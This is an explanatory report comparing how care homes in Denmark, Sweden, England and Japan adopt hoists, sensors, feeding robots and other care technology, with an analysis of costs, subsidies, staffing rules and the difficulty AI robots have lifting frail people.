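No Europe-wide survey counts care robots. The closest is the workplace survey that EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, repeats every five years. In 2024 its interviewers asked more than 41,000 workplaces in 30 countries whether they used "robots that interact with workers". EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* gives no robot figure for care. A breakdown by sector wouldn't help much, because the agency groups care homes with hospitals and the question doesn't distinguish robots that carry laundry from robots that lift people.

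Several robots have become well known in Germany through research projects and trials, including the humanoid Pepper, a talking robot called Navel, and GARMI, a two-armed machine from the Technical University of Munich. But a trial usually involves a few machines for a limited time, with researchers on hand, so it doesn't show how many homes went on to use a robot.

England's official survey of care technology has no category for robots such as Paro or for lifting machines. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) covers 1,085 providers. The department offered them eight categories: video calls, sensors, personal alarms, health apps, smart speakers, voice-operated or remote-controlled devices, virtual reality and smartwatches.

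Sensors were the most common technology, used by 43% of providers, while 27% used no care technology. That is close to the Japanese rate of sensor use among residential providers, even though 57% of the English respondents provide care in people's own homes, where Japanese providers rarely use sensors. The English category is probably broader, since it includes any equipment that helps prevent falls. The survey was voluntary, and the department warns against using it to plan for the whole sector.

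Two patterns match Japan more clearly. Larger English providers were more likely to have sensors, with 57% of those supporting 200 or more people having them, compared with 20% of those supporting ten or fewer. Record software also spread quickly once the government supported it, from 41% of registered providers in December 2021 to 80% in July 2025.

### Sweden: widely available, little used

Swedish municipalities are responsible for eldercare, and the National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) surveys them every year. Its *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2025* (2025) has answers from 263 municipalities, 91% of the total. All of those that answered the questions on housing for older people had sensors there, such as door, fall or movement alarms, compared with 92% in 2021.

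A municipality counts as having a technology if it runs a pilot or offers the technology to everyone eligible, even if nobody has taken it up. The number of users is often tiny. Of the municipalities that offer daytime supervision at home by camera or similar equipment, 41% have no users, and the median is one user. Eight municipalities account for about three-quarters of the 5,408 users of GPS alarms, which help staff find people who get lost.

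The clearest growth is in medicine dispensers, which remind people to take their medicine, release the right dose and alert the care provider if something goes wrong. The share of municipalities offering them rose from 42% in 2023 to 62% in 2025, and the number of users more than doubled, from 1,451 to 3,285. A dispenser is arguably closer to a care robot than a bed sensor is, because it acts physically, but it does not touch the user. The number of users is still small for a country with more than half a million people over 80.

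Socialstyrelsen also asked municipalities what share of the people who could benefit from each technology already had it. One municipality with a single user of night-time camera supervision estimated that it had reached everyone suitable, while others with 60 or more users estimated at most 10%. Estimates varied just as widely among municipalities of similar size. They are partly guesswork, but they also suggest that managers have very different ideas of who the technology is for. Some municipalities added that people had turned it down out of worry or fear.

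These figures can't show whether Swedish homes use lifting machines, because Socialstyrelsen's eldercare tables have no category for machines that lift people or keep them company. Socialstyrelsen defines welfare technology as digital technology that maintains or increases a person's safety, activity, participation or independence. The category closest to a Japanese type of bodily care device is the continence sensor, which 19% of municipalities had in 2025, compared with 23% in 2022.

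### Denmark's 500 million kroner target

Denmark counted machines that handle people. From 2014 to 2016, its municipalities ran a joint programme to spread technology they considered mature, and KL, their association, measured the results. The programme aimed to free at least 500 million kroner (about €67 million) a year by 2017.

The programme had four parts. The first was "from two to one", in which one worker with a hoist, electric bath chair or electric toilet chair replaces two workers lifting by hand. The others were toilets that wash and dry the user, feeding robots, and a method for making better use of ordinary aids in rehabilitation. KL's *Slutmåling* (2017), the final evaluation, has data from 88 of the 98 municipalities, covering 95% of the population.

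| Technology | Bought by end of 2016 | In use | Share in use | Yearly saving from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling hoists | 31,317 | 29,385 | 94% | 332 million kroner, together with the chairs |
| Electric bath and toilet chairs | 5,626 | 5,479 | 97% | Included above |
| Wash-and-dry toilets | 5,267 | 4,598 | 87% | 114 million kroner |
| Feeding robots | 193 | 98 | 51% | 1 million kroner |

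The method for using ordinary aids accounts for another 74 million kroner, bringing the total to 521 million. KL concluded that the municipalities had met the target.

About a quarter of the 521 million kroner is an estimate. Many municipalities had bought hoists or toilets but couldn't document any saving, so KL assumed they saved the average amount per device documented by the municipalities that could. This added 99 million kroner for lifting and 33 million for toilets. Without the estimate, the total is 389 million, well short of the target.

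The estimate assumes that municipalities with no documented saving gained as much per device as those that reported savings. This probably overstates their gains, because municipalities that saved a lot had more to document, although some kept poor records and might have saved as much. To reach 500 million, the municipalities with no documented saving would have needed to save about 84% as much per device as those that reported savings. The ten municipalities that sent no data may have added a little, but they have only 5% of the population.

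Much of the saving also didn't free up money. Asked about the gains from lifting equipment, 25 municipalities said they had cut a budget, 15 said they could do more with the same budget, and 7 said both. Several couldn't separate the effect of the equipment from that of rehabilitation programmes running at the same time. The benefit of the toilets can be hard to turn into savings because someone who no longer needs help on the toilet may still need a worker to visit to help with washing and dressing.

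If a full-time care worker cost 400,000 kroner a year, the saving of 521 million kroner would pay for about 1,300 posts. That is about 1.7% of the 76,527 care helpers and assistants employed by Danish municipalities and regions in May 2023, or 1.3% without KL's estimates. The Japanese time studies suggest a similar saving of about 2% from sensors and software, though the Danish saving came mainly from lifting.

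### Why half the feeding robots sat idle

A feeding robot brings food from a plate to the mouth of someone who can't use their arms or hands well. It is the only machine in the Danish programme that clearly counts as a robot, and it fared worst. The number municipalities owned rose by 96 during the programme, but the number in use rose by only 34. Eldercare services were using 52 of the 129 they had bought, while services for disabled people were using 46 of their 64.

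KL explains that not everyone who needs help at meals can use the robot, and that staff need to know the machine well and assess the person's abilities carefully. Many of the disabled users were probably alert people with weak arms, who could learn to work the robot. A nursing home resident who needs feeding may also have dementia or trouble swallowing, in which case a worker has to stay at the table even if the robot does the feeding.

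Fifteen municipalities identified only 46 older people who could benefit from a feeding robot, and twelve identified only 37 disabled people. Almost all the municipalities said the robots offered no savings. Those that used them mentioned other benefits, such as letting people eat at their own pace and join in a meal with others, so a feeding robot may still be worth having for the few people it suits.

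When the trade newspaper Kommunen checked some years later, the municipality of Ballerup, near Copenhagen, had only one resident using a feeding robot. Kommunen's *Eksperter advarer* reported that few of Ballerup's older residents had benefited from the special toilets either, and that its nursing homes had decided the toilets weren't relevant to them. Nationally, KL's evaluation had found lifting technology fully in place in 51 municipalities, the toilets in 24 and feeding robots in 12.

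### A larger target

Denmark's 2022 digital strategy aimed to use new technology to free 10,000 full-time posts across the public sector over ten years, nearly eight times the 1,300 or so posts that the earlier programme's savings would pay for. Ballerup's chief executive, Eik Møller, told Kommunen that the 10,000 figure was a case of "think of a number".

Jon Aaen, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, described how such numbers can come about. Before anyone has tried the technology, a planner assumes, for example, that half of the people who receive a service can use it, and multiplies from there. The Danish feeding robots illustrate the risk, because finding out how few people could use them required assessing individuals.

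In 2023 the Danish care technology network CareNet, an industry association and a technology institute surveyed the people in charge of welfare technology in 82 Danish municipalities. CareNet's *Velfærdsteknologi i de danske kommuner 2023* (2023) reports that 51.2% said the technology had so far met its potential only to a lesser degree, and 2.4% said it had done so to a high degree. The answers are sobering because the respondents' job is to promote the technology and the organisers had no reason to make it look bad.

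The respondents blamed practical implementation most often (55.6%), followed by money (53.1%) and acceptance by staff (33.3%). Only 17.3% blamed immature technology, about half the share of a year earlier. The drop is too sudden to reflect better machines alone, but even the earlier figure put technology well behind implementation. The question was about products that municipalities could already buy, so the answers can't show that robots that don't work yet, such as machines for dressing or washing people, would face only organisational problems.

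Almost all of them still wanted to continue. Four in five expected their municipality to do more with welfare technology, 92.7% said it improved people's quality of life, and about 80% said it made staff's work physically easier. Nine in ten reported some or a lot of difficulty recruiting care staff.

### How ceiling hoists cut a two-person job to one

To use a ceiling hoist, a worker rolls the resident to one side, slides a sling underneath, clips it to the hoist and presses a button, and the motor takes the whole weight. The worker then pushes the resident along the rail to the wheelchair or toilet and lowers them into it. The hoist hangs over the bed all day, so nobody has to fetch or store it.

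If lifts take the times assumed in the earlier bed-to-wheelchair example, a machine kept at the bedside saves a minute of staff time per lift compared with two workers lifting by hand. It also frees the second worker to work elsewhere.

Danish municipalities had most of their hoists before the programme began. KL's main tables show that the number in use rose by about 15% between 2014 and 2016, while its summary gives 5%, but at least 25,000 were already there. The savings therefore came largely from managers no longer sending two workers to do a job that one could do with a hoist.

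KL asked what share of transfers had gone from two workers to one. In eldercare, the municipalities with the best results had one worker moving up to 95% of the people concerned. Staff no longer had to wait for a colleague and could plan their own rounds. But the change took longer than many managers had expected, and 16 municipalities lowered their forecasts of 2016 savings from lifting. A few municipalities said some people had become frailer and needed two workers again.

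Ceiling hoists don't suit every building. Møller said Ballerup has to check, among other things, whether the structure can bear the load and whether safety law allows the installation. Installing a ceiling rail also costs more and takes longer than bringing in a mobile lift, which is one reason a home might prefer the mobile lift even though it is slower to use.

### Rules on lifting and evidence on injuries

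European law gives employers a reason to buy hoists even when they don't save time. A 1990 EU directive requires employers, where possible, to reorganise work or use mechanical equipment to avoid manual handling that could injure workers' backs. Japan's health ministry has advised since 2013 that care staff should generally not lift people by hand, but this guidance is not legally binding.

Heavy lifting continues in Europe despite the rules. In EU-OSHA's 2024 survey, 52% of EU workplaces reported lifting or moving people or heavy loads as a risk, the same as in 2019. This figure covers all industries, so it is a weak guide to care homes. But EU-OSHA's *Human health and social work activities* lists lifting among the main physical risks that employers report in health and care.

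Lifting equipment seems to reduce injury rates when it comes with training and a policy on when to use it, according to EU-OSHA's *Musculoskeletal health and risk factors in the health and social care sector*, which summarises earlier studies. The review also finds that workers underuse assistive devices because they are short of time, don't know about them or lack training. Japanese care homes gave many of the same reasons for leaving machines idle.

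The Danish evidence that hoists made the work safer is weaker than the evidence that they often let one worker do the job of two. Municipalities listed better working postures among the main benefits of their hoists, but KL collected managers' opinions, not injury records. A one-person lift with a hoist should strain the back less than a two-person lift by hand, but it would be useful to know how the injury rate changed as municipalities sent fewer workers.

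### Danish hoists and Japanese transfer aids

Japan has few hoists in its care facilities compared with Denmark. Judging by the health ministry's 2025 survey, roughly one in ten Japanese residential and short-stay providers has a sling lift, and there is only about one transfer aid of any kind for every two providers. In 2016, 88 Danish municipalities, with an average population of about 60,000, had about 330 ceiling hoists each in use.

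The Danish hoists also stayed in use once installed. At the end of 2016, only 6% of those bought were not in use, and some of these may have been awaiting installation. In Japan, nearly one in five providers that own transfer aids have stopped using them altogether. The Danish figure is a share of devices and the Japanese one is a share of providers, so a fairer comparison would probably show a wider gap.

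Most Japanese owners of transfer aids had hoists too, so the contrast with Denmark isn't simply between hoists that work and robots that fail. The countries differ in how many hoists a home has, whether it keeps them where residents need them, and whether one worker may use them alone. The Japanese government's robot programme offered little help with the first two because the official list of supported devices excludes sling hoists.

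### Robot seals and vacuum cleaners

Denmark was an early adopter of Paro, the robot seal. According to Robohub's *Service robots boost Danish welfare*, a 2008 study found that it soothed people with dementia and helped them communicate. The Danish Council of Ethics held a public debate around the country on new technologies and published some of the world's first recommendations on social robots. It called for continued ethical scrutiny as the robots develop.

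Paro became one of the most widely used social robots in Danish nursing homes, but KL's programme didn't include it, so there is no count comparable to the one for hoists. KL's *Statusrapport 2020* (2020) only lists robot pets among the technologies that municipalities use, along with feeding robots, robot vacuum cleaners and service robots that move waste and laundry. In the trials, Paro had small effects on agitation and did little better than a plush toy, so even a high count would not be strong evidence that it helps.

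Robot vacuum cleaners work well enough that many people buy them for their own homes, and cleaning needs no contact with a frail body. *Carebots and the care crisis* (2024), a critical paper on care automation, argues that robots have far more potential in cleaning, logistics and reception than in direct care. In Denmark, the dispute is about what happens to the time the vacuums save.

In 2025 Pia Kjærsgaard, a member of the Danish parliament (Folketinget), asked the minister for older people how much extra time for conversation and care an older person gets after receiving a robot vacuum cleaner. In a reply published by the parliament, the minister argued that when technology takes over routine tasks, staff can spend more of their time on human contact. That is possible, but a municipality can also respond by shortening the visit, which would leave an older person who used to chat with the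 cleaner with less company.

In a 2024 Danish poll for Ældre Sagen, an organisation for older people, 76% of respondents worried fully or partly that municipalities introduce welfare technology to save money rather than to meet older people's needs. Only 3% wanted the time it frees to go towards municipal savings. According to Ældre Sagen's *Befolkningens holdning til velfærdsteknologi* (2024), 67% also disagreed that older people should have to buy their own robot vacuum cleaner when a municipality stops vacuuming for those who can't clean.

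Staff in Danish nursing homes are less hostile than the workers at Sakura were, but they share some of their concerns. *The promise of assistive technology in institutionalized old age care*, a study from the Danish social science institute VIVE, describes care workers who felt less physical strain and had more control over their work, but who objected to replacing human contact with technology. Municipal leaders emphasised savings, a better working environment and residents' quality of life. The researchers found that residents' experience of the technology was often overlooked.

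### What became of EU-funded robots

In *Comparing the Development and Commercialization of Care Robots*, James Wright, the anthropologist who studied Sakura, estimates that the EU and Japan have each spent hundreds of millions of euros on developing care robots. Wright compares their efforts since the late 1990s and examines how far governments have treated care robotics as an industry or as a field of research.

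In the 2010s, several EU projects built mobile robots for older people living at home or in care homes. Hobbit was meant to prevent and detect falls, MARIO was a companion for people with dementia, and GrowMeUp was supposed to adapt to its user's habits. None of them became a product that care providers commonly buy.

The projects may still have been worthwhile as research. They tested robots with older people outside the laboratory, and some European companies used the results. But a research project can succeed by testing a prototype and publishing the findings, after which its university partners move on to the next grant. Turning the prototype into a product takes years of work on reliability, safety certification, repairs and price, which research grants rarely cover.

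Japan aimed more directly at products by subsidising developers to build the device types on its official list, then helping providers buy them. More robots went on sale there, but the ones that lift or steady people are still uncommon in its care homes. The difficulty of turning prototypes into products can therefore explain only part of the problem.

### What could explain the differences

The most important difference is probably who pays for the equipment and who saves money by using it. A Danish municipality assesses how much help a person needs, pays for the hours and buys the hoist. If one worker can do the lift alone, the municipality can stop paying for a second, and several municipalities told KL that they had approved fewer home visits by a second helper. A Japanese nursing home buys the machine itself, receives a fixed price per resident and has to keep a minimum number of staff.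 English providers also buy their own equipment, and 73% named set-up costs as a barrier to adopting care technology.

The Danish incentive is stronger in home care. When two workers have to meet at someone's house to lift them, both spend time travelling and one may have to wait for the other, so replacing the second worker saves more than the minutes of the lift. Only 2.4% of Japanese visiting services have a transfer aid. The gap between the countries may be smaller than this suggests, because people in Japan can rent a lift for use at home through long-term care insurance, and a survey of providers would miss these lifts.

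Migrant labour is a weaker explanation. European employers can recruit from other EU countries without visas, which might reduce the pressure to automate, whereas Japan has opened up to foreign care workers only gradually. But nine in ten Danish municipalities have trouble recruiting, and the Danish finance ministry projects a shortage of 17,000 care workers in 2030. Denmark also mechanised lifting more than Japan did, the opposite of what we would expect if easier access to migrant workers reduced automation.

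Purchase subsidies don't explain the pattern either. Japan has subsidised care robots in most prefectures since the late 2010s, yet its providers have few lifting machines, while Danish municipalities expected their equipment to pay for itself. Subsidies probably sped up the spread of sensors in Japan, but a similar share of English providers have them. In Denmark, the buyer's ability to keep the savings seems to have mattered more than a discount on the machine.

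## Is the obstacle the machines, the money or the rules?

After the subsidy, an average transfer aid costs a Japanese care home about a third of one care worker's monthly pay, so price can't be the main reason so few homes have one. A bigger obstacle is that a home rarely makes any money from the minutes a machine saves, because its prices are fixed, its beds are full and some of its income depends on having plenty of staff. Many small and visiting providers go without because no device on sale does much for them.

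### Four explanations

Each of the usual explanations for slow adoption predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were the main obstacle |
|---|---|
| The devices do too little | Providers turn them down even when the government pays most of the price |
| They cost too much | Cheap devices spread first, and providers without any apply for subsidies |
| Rules stop homes from keeping the savings | Homes buy devices to reduce strain but don't cut staff, and adoption rises when the rules loosen |
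| People resist them | Staff or residents block devices that managers want |

The explanations overlap. A manager who complains about a machine's cost may really be complaining that it saves almost nothing, which would make it too expensive at nearly any price.

### What providers without technology say

In the health ministry's 2025 survey, 1,292 providers said they had none of the devices on its list. The ministry asked them why and let them give several reasons.

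| Reason | Share of the 1,292 |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost | 67.9% |
| Running cost | 48.8% |
| Staff would need training and new routines | 36.1% |
| Hard to choose a device that fits the provider's problems | 32.1% |
| Storage, preparation and upkeep look like a lot of work | 30.0% |
| No problem that calls for technology | 29.3% |
| No technology suited to the work | 27.9% |
| Too little data on the benefits | 24.2% |
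| Worries about safety | 15.6% |
| Reluctance to use technology | 8.0% |

Providers cited the purchase cost as an obstacle far more often than anything else. But only 85 of them had ever applied for a subsidy, and 870 said they never had. At least 455 must therefore have cited the cost without ever applying for a subsidy.

Of the 870 respondents, 49.4% said there was no device they wanted, while only 11.0% said the subsidy was too small. Another 22.5% didn't know about the subsidies, which better publicity could fix. These answers are better evidence that the devices do too little than that they cost too much.

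They are weaker evidence about lifting machines than they seem, though. Visiting services make up 40% of the providers without technology in the ministry's random sample, and day services another 24%. A care manager's office may not want a device because it has nobody to lift.

The questionnaire also had no option for fixed prices or staffing rules, so a manager who thought a machine would never pay for itself under those rules would probably have ticked "purchase cost".

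### Prices and subsidies

Prices don't predict which devices spread. This table compares what providers paid with the adoption rates for residential and short-stay services.

| Device type | Average price | Median price | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record software (whole system) | ¥4.65 million | ¥2.50 million | 56.4% |
| Monitoring device | ¥254,000 | ¥150,000 | 47.2% |
| Bathing aid | ¥3.32 million | ¥2.67 million | 26.2% |
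| Transfer aid | ¥570,000 | ¥474,000 | 15.8% |
| Mobility aid | ¥518,000 | ¥500,000 | 4.4% |
| Communication device | ¥394,000 | ¥250,000 | 2.9% |
| Toileting aid | ¥418,000 | ¥330,000 | 2.2% |

The two types of eldercare robot with the highest total cost per provider are among the three most common. Monitoring devices are cheap individually, but providers that have them own 30 on average, at a total cost of about 7.6 million yen. Providers with transfer aids own 3.4 on average, worth about 1.9 million yen. Homes have managed to pay for equipment that they use all day.

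The figures for transfer aids combine very different products. The health ministry's *Labour-Saving Investment Promotion Plan* (2025) gives prices of 700,000 to 1.8 million yen for lifts and 80,000 to 1.5 million yen for assist suits.

Under the current 22-billion-yen scheme, the national government and the prefecture pay four-fifths of a device's price, up from three-quarters a year earlier. The subsidy is capped at 1 million yen for each transfer or bathing aid and 300,000 yen for most other devices. According to *Trends in Care Technology Policy*, a second, permanent fund pays at least half, or at least three-quarters if the home promises to make its staffing more efficient and pass any financial gain on to staff. In return, providers have to write an improvement plan, take outside advice and report on the results.

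Subsidies seem to have helped sensors spread. Of the 2,705 providers using monitoring devices, 40.4% named a subsidy as one reason they bought them. Among providers with bathing aids, the share was 23.0%, although those machines cost 13 times as much. Part of the difference is because homes bought many of their bathing aids before subsidies were common.

The budget would run short if every provider applied. Japan has about 208,000 care providers, so the 22 billion yen budget comes to roughly 106,000 yen each, less than a quarter of the subsidy on one average transfer aid. Support also varies by prefecture. In September 2026, a national association of social welfare corporations, the non-profits that run most nursing homes, asked the government to even out these differences, according to the welfare newspaper Fukushi Shimbun.

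### Does a transfer aid pay for itself?

The government says a transfer aid saves 9 minutes of staff time per toileting visit when one worker replaces two. In November 2026 Fukushi Shimbun put average pay for care workers at 349,000 yen a month. They work 145.8 hours a month on average, according to the full report of the ministry's survey, so an hour costs about 2,400 yen and a minute about 40. The hourly figure is rough because the hours include part-timers, whom the pay figure probably leaves out, and the pay excludes the employer's social insurance contributions.

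Nine minutes are then worth about 360 yen, so an average transfer aid bought at full price pays for itself after about 1,600 uses. With the subsidy, the home pays 114,000 yen and needs about 320 uses to recover that. The last column below shows the most expensive lift, which still costs the home 800,000 yen because the subsidy is capped.

| Uses per day | Average aid, no subsidy | Average aid, subsidised | ¥1.8 million lift, subsidised |
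|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 years | 10 months | 6 years |
| 3 | 17 months | 3.5 months | 2 years |
| 8 | 6.5 months | 6 weeks | 9 months |

On paper, then, any home where two workers regularly take a resident to the toilet should buy an average aid, even without a subsidy.

The calculation depends on the 9-minute figure, and the evidence for it is very thin. According to the ministry's plan, it comes from five residents, with 14 toileting visits before the change and 15 after. All of them lived in homes that had managed to go from two workers to one. Two workers each spent 8.6 minutes moving the resident before the change, and one worker spent 8.2 minutes afterwards. The machine hardly shortened the task, so nearly all the saving came from sending one worker instead of two.

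If a home keeps sending two workers, each use saves less than a minute of staff time, worth about 32 yen. At three uses a day, an average aid would take more than three years to pay for itself with the subsidy and about 16 years without it. Some homes may never recover the cost. In a government trial in fiscal 2022, the time workers spent preparing free-standing aids and giving direct care rose by about 12 minutes. Wearable aids saved about 5 minutes in the same trial.

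The price of the machine matters much less in this calculation than whether managers change how many people they send. Danish municipalities made that change for many residents, and most of their savings from hoists came from it.

### Why saved minutes don't become saved money

Even if a transfer aid does save 9 minutes per use, the saving is worth 360 yen to the home only if the home pays for 9 fewer minutes of work. At three uses a day, the aid would free about 14 hours a month, or a tenth of one worker's time. Most care workers are paid a monthly salary, so the home usually can't cut its wage bill by a tenth of a worker's pay.

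A provider could use the time to cut overtime. The average provider in the survey has about 18 care workers, who each do 4.6 hours of overtime a month, or 83 hours in total. It could cut 14 of those hours, but only if the freed minutes come near the end of a shift, because time saved helping a resident to the toilet at ten in the morning doesn't help anyone go home on time.

Most businesses could also use the time saved to serve more customers or charge for a better service. Japanese nursing homes can do little of either, because they are about 97% full and the government sets their prices. But a home that has closed beds for lack of staff could use the time to reopen them. In April 2026 a paper for the government's working group on AI and semiconductors listed fixed prices first among the institutional problems for robots in care. It also listed unclear safety categories and uncertainty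 about who is liable when a robot injures a resident. Those two problems matter much more for a machine that lifts people than for a bed sensor.

A home could still save money by replacing fewer of the workers who leave. The legal minimum limits how far it can cut staff, but most homes employ more people than the law requires. Even a specified facility with 90 residents, which must have 30 workers, has about 35 on average.

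However, the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, argued in November 2026 that homes tend not to reduce staffing because they lose some extra payments if they use technology to do so. The council wants the government to cut those payments, loosen their conditions and eventually pay for results such as higher productivity and wages.

The council also said surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and productivity or wages. It blamed the payments for this, but devices that save very little time would produce the same result. The council's job is to restrain public spending, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation that leads to lower payments.

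Managers and the council also disagree about how much money homes have. Fukushi Shimbun reported that about 40% of providers lost money in the ministry's 2025 figures, and the association of social welfare corporations said about half of its special nursing homes were in deficit. The council says care providers' finances are strong compared with the past and with other industries. A home that is losing money has good reason to ignore savings that don't leave it with more cash.

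The government does offer one direct reward, the monthly technology payment. The higher tier is worth 100 units per resident each month and the lower tier 10, at about 10 yen a unit. A home with 90 residents would get about 1.08 million yen a year on the higher tier and 108,000 on the lower. The higher tier requires monitoring for every resident. If the home had no monitors, buying 90 at the average price would cost 22.8 million yen, or 4.6 million after the subsidy. The extra income would take nearly five years to cover the subsidized cost.

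This helps explain why so few homes are on the higher tier. Of 2,445 providers on the lower tier, 61.6% said they would struggle to install monitors for everyone, and 37.8% said the work involved was too much for the money. The association of social welfare corporations has asked for a tier in between.

### Staffing at 0.9

The 2024 exception for specified facilities lets homes that use technology operate with fewer staff. A home with 90 residents can have 27 direct-care staff, or 0.9 for every three residents, instead of the 30 normally required.

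Besides completing the three-month trial, a home must guarantee proper breaks, check its equipment regularly, train its staff and arrange for people living nearby to come in during an emergency. A committee that includes care staff must review the results.

At current pay, three posts cost about 12.6 million yen a year, more than a hundred times what the home pays for a subsidised transfer aid. By mid-January 2026, local governments had told the ministry of 27 homes that had applied, out of about 6,500 specified facilities. Many more should have applied if the legal minimum were the main obstacle.

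Of the 479 specified facilities in the survey that weren't using the exception, only 6.5% were considering it, 26.7% had no plans to use it and 43.6% didn't know. The most common reasons for not using it were the difficulty of running several technologies at once (39.0%) and not wanting to staff at the lower level (38.2%). An average specified facility with 90 residents has 35 workers. It could already lose five under the normal rule and would have to lose about eight to reach the 27 the exception allows, so the exception helps only homes that are already close to the minimum.

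The early results look good, but only eight of the homes had reported data by the time of the survey. Their staff did 1.3 hours of overtime a month, compared with 4.7 at providers that claim the technology payment, and took about 13 days of paid leave a year, compared with fewer than 10. The seven that reported staffing averaged 0.90, so they seem to have used the allowance in full. Homes that volunteer for such a scheme are also likely to be unusually well run.

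One of the homes using the exception told the ministry that it had moved older workers into a daytime role without bodily care. Some staff had reacted badly to the new arrangements, and managers found it hard to persuade everyone to accept them.

The government may extend the exception to nursing homes if trials there go well. Opposition is already strong. At an upper-house hearing in June 2026, several witnesses said that loosening staffing rules would add to care workers' load and that the government shouldn't do it lightly, according to Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper.

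### Do people resist the machines?

Only 8.0% of the providers without technology gave reluctance as a reason, but managers filled in the form, and care workers might have answered differently. Of the 126 providers using both transfer and mobility aids, 49.2% said that care workers or other front-line staff had proposed buying them. So not all staff respond like those at Sakura, the nursing home that tried and rejected a lifting machine, although these 126 providers are unusually committed to such equipment.

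Chiba University surveyed 4,890 people in Japan, including older people, their families, care staff and robot developers, about robots for home care. The published results cover 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers. The researchers describe users as broadly open to the idea. People under 65 were the most willing to use them, for their own care and for a relative's. People who followed news about robots were also more willing than others.

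About 80% of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share them with robot companies. A bed sensor or camera could meet more resistance over privacy than a hoist, which records nothing.

The survey is evidence against the idea that Japanese people reject care robots outright, but it is weak evidence about lifting machines in nursing homes. Most of the people approached aren't in the published results, and those who replied may like robots more than the rest. The questions were about a robot that most respondents had never used. Older people, who are the most likely to need lifting, were less willing than those under 65.

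Opposition to what employers might do once they have the machines is clearer. On 26 November 2026 the health ministry proposed a change to night staffing in group homes for people with dementia, which house residents in units of up to nine. Each unit must currently have at least one worker at night. Under the proposal, one worker could cover two adjoining units if the home has sensors that alert staff, fire equipment such as sprinklers, and arrangements for nursing support and emergency help.

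Monitoring sensors save each worker 17 minutes a night, which is worth about 500,000 yen a year for two workers. The proposed rule would let the home remove one of the two, saving about 7 million yen a year, or about 14 times as much, counting only eight hours a night. Sensors for 18 residents cost about 4.6 million yen at the average price, so the home would recover the full cost in about eight months.

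Several members of the ministry's advisory committee objected that one person couldn't cope with two emergencies at once and would find it hard to take a proper break, the trade news site Kaigo News Joint reported in *Dementia Group Homes: One Night Worker for Two Units* (2026). The member representing people with dementia and their families opposed the plan outright. The second worker is there partly for the rare night when two residents need help at the same time, and a sensor that reports both emergencies can't provide that help. Other members supported the proposal, and some suggested testing the sensors first while keeping two workers on duty.

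## Can newer AI robots do bodily care?

AI-controlled robots gained many new manual skills in 2026, including tying knots and sorting parts in a car factory. In care homes and hospitals, they have mostly kept people company, led exercise classes and run errands. The clearest recent case of an AI robot moving a person's body took place in a laboratory, with a researcher playing the patient.

### Why a person is harder to move than a box

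Once a robot has a firm grip on a box, the rest of the move is predictable because the box keeps its shape. A person is less predictable to move because their body bends at the neck, hips and knees, which shifts their weight. If a resident's knees give way while she is half standing, the load on whoever is helping her can jump from a few kilos to most of her weight.

There are also few good places to hold her. Pulling on an arm can injure the shoulder, and dragging frail skin across a sheet can tear it. Pain is often the first sign that something is wrong, but a resident with dementia may not be able to say where it hurts.

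How much a person cooperates also varies. Someone who can stand up with a little help after breakfast may be too tired by four o'clock, or may not understand why a stranger is touching her. Care workers deal with this by talking to her, waiting, and feeling whether she is pushing with her legs. A robot would have to do something similar, and quickly, because a person who slips falls half a metre in about a third of a second.

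Engineers usually make robots safe around people by limiting their force and speed, which is difficult when the job is lifting. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for factory robots that work alongside people, caps the steady force of accidental contact at 210 newtons on the back and 220 on the thighs. It bases these limits on the force at which healthy adults start to feel pain. A resident who weighs 50 kg presses down with about 490 newtons. If a robot held her with one arm behind her back and one under her thighs, each arm would carry about 245 newtons, which exceeds both limits. A wide, padded arm can spread that load, so lifting isn't impossible, but the robot still has to be strong enough to hold her weight.

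The robot also has to be heavy. If it holds a 50-kg person half a metre in front of its wheels or feet, it tips forward unless its own weight balances the person's. A 150-kg robot needs its centre of gravity at least 17 cm behind its front edge. The Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that many researchers use, weighs about 35 kg and would need its centre of gravity 70 cm behind its toes, which isn't possible for a robot its size. Many of the most impressive recent results come from machines that are too light to lift an adult, whatever software they run.

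### RIKEN's lifting robots

RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, built robots specifically to lift patients. *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011) describes a machine, developed with Tokai Rubber Industries, that could lift a patient weighing up to 80 kg from bedding on the floor into a wheelchair. It used precise tactile sensors and flexible motor control to handle the patient. In 2015, RIKEN and the same company, by then renamed Sumitomo Riko, presented Robear. *Engineering a robot that assists in direct nursing care* describes it as an experimental robot that could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair.

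Neither became a product that care homes could buy. Homes that wanted a lifting machine mostly bought sling hoists. A robot could lift a cooperative adult in a laboratory by 2011, but 15 years later that has made almost no difference to care work. A demonstration with a calm volunteer doesn't show whether a robot can lift residents who are in pain, confused or frightened, and a home would still have needed someone to bring the robot, position it and watch.

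### How robots learn now

RIKEN's engineers had to work out in advance how their robots should move. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the large majority of industrial robots in use still follow a script or a remote operator.

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot, so that developers can adapt it to a new job without training a new model from scratch. The most common type is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the table", and produces movements of the robot's arms and hands.

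These models learn mainly from examples. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard household tests explains that someone usually steers a robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings so the robot can do it. Developers add videos and practice in simulators because steering a robot by hand is slow. A model trained on enough variety needs less new data each time. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that one of its models could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

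General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, have recently become good at controlling robots. In mid-2026 Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller. By late November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system built specially for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

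Learning from examples suits jobs where mistakes do little harm. Developers can collect data from a robot that repeatedly drops socks, but they can't risk it dropping a resident. They could instead record care workers, practise on mannequins and healthy volunteers, or simulate the body. None of these gives much data on how a frail 88-year-old with dementia reacts when a lift goes wrong, which is when the robot's response matters most.

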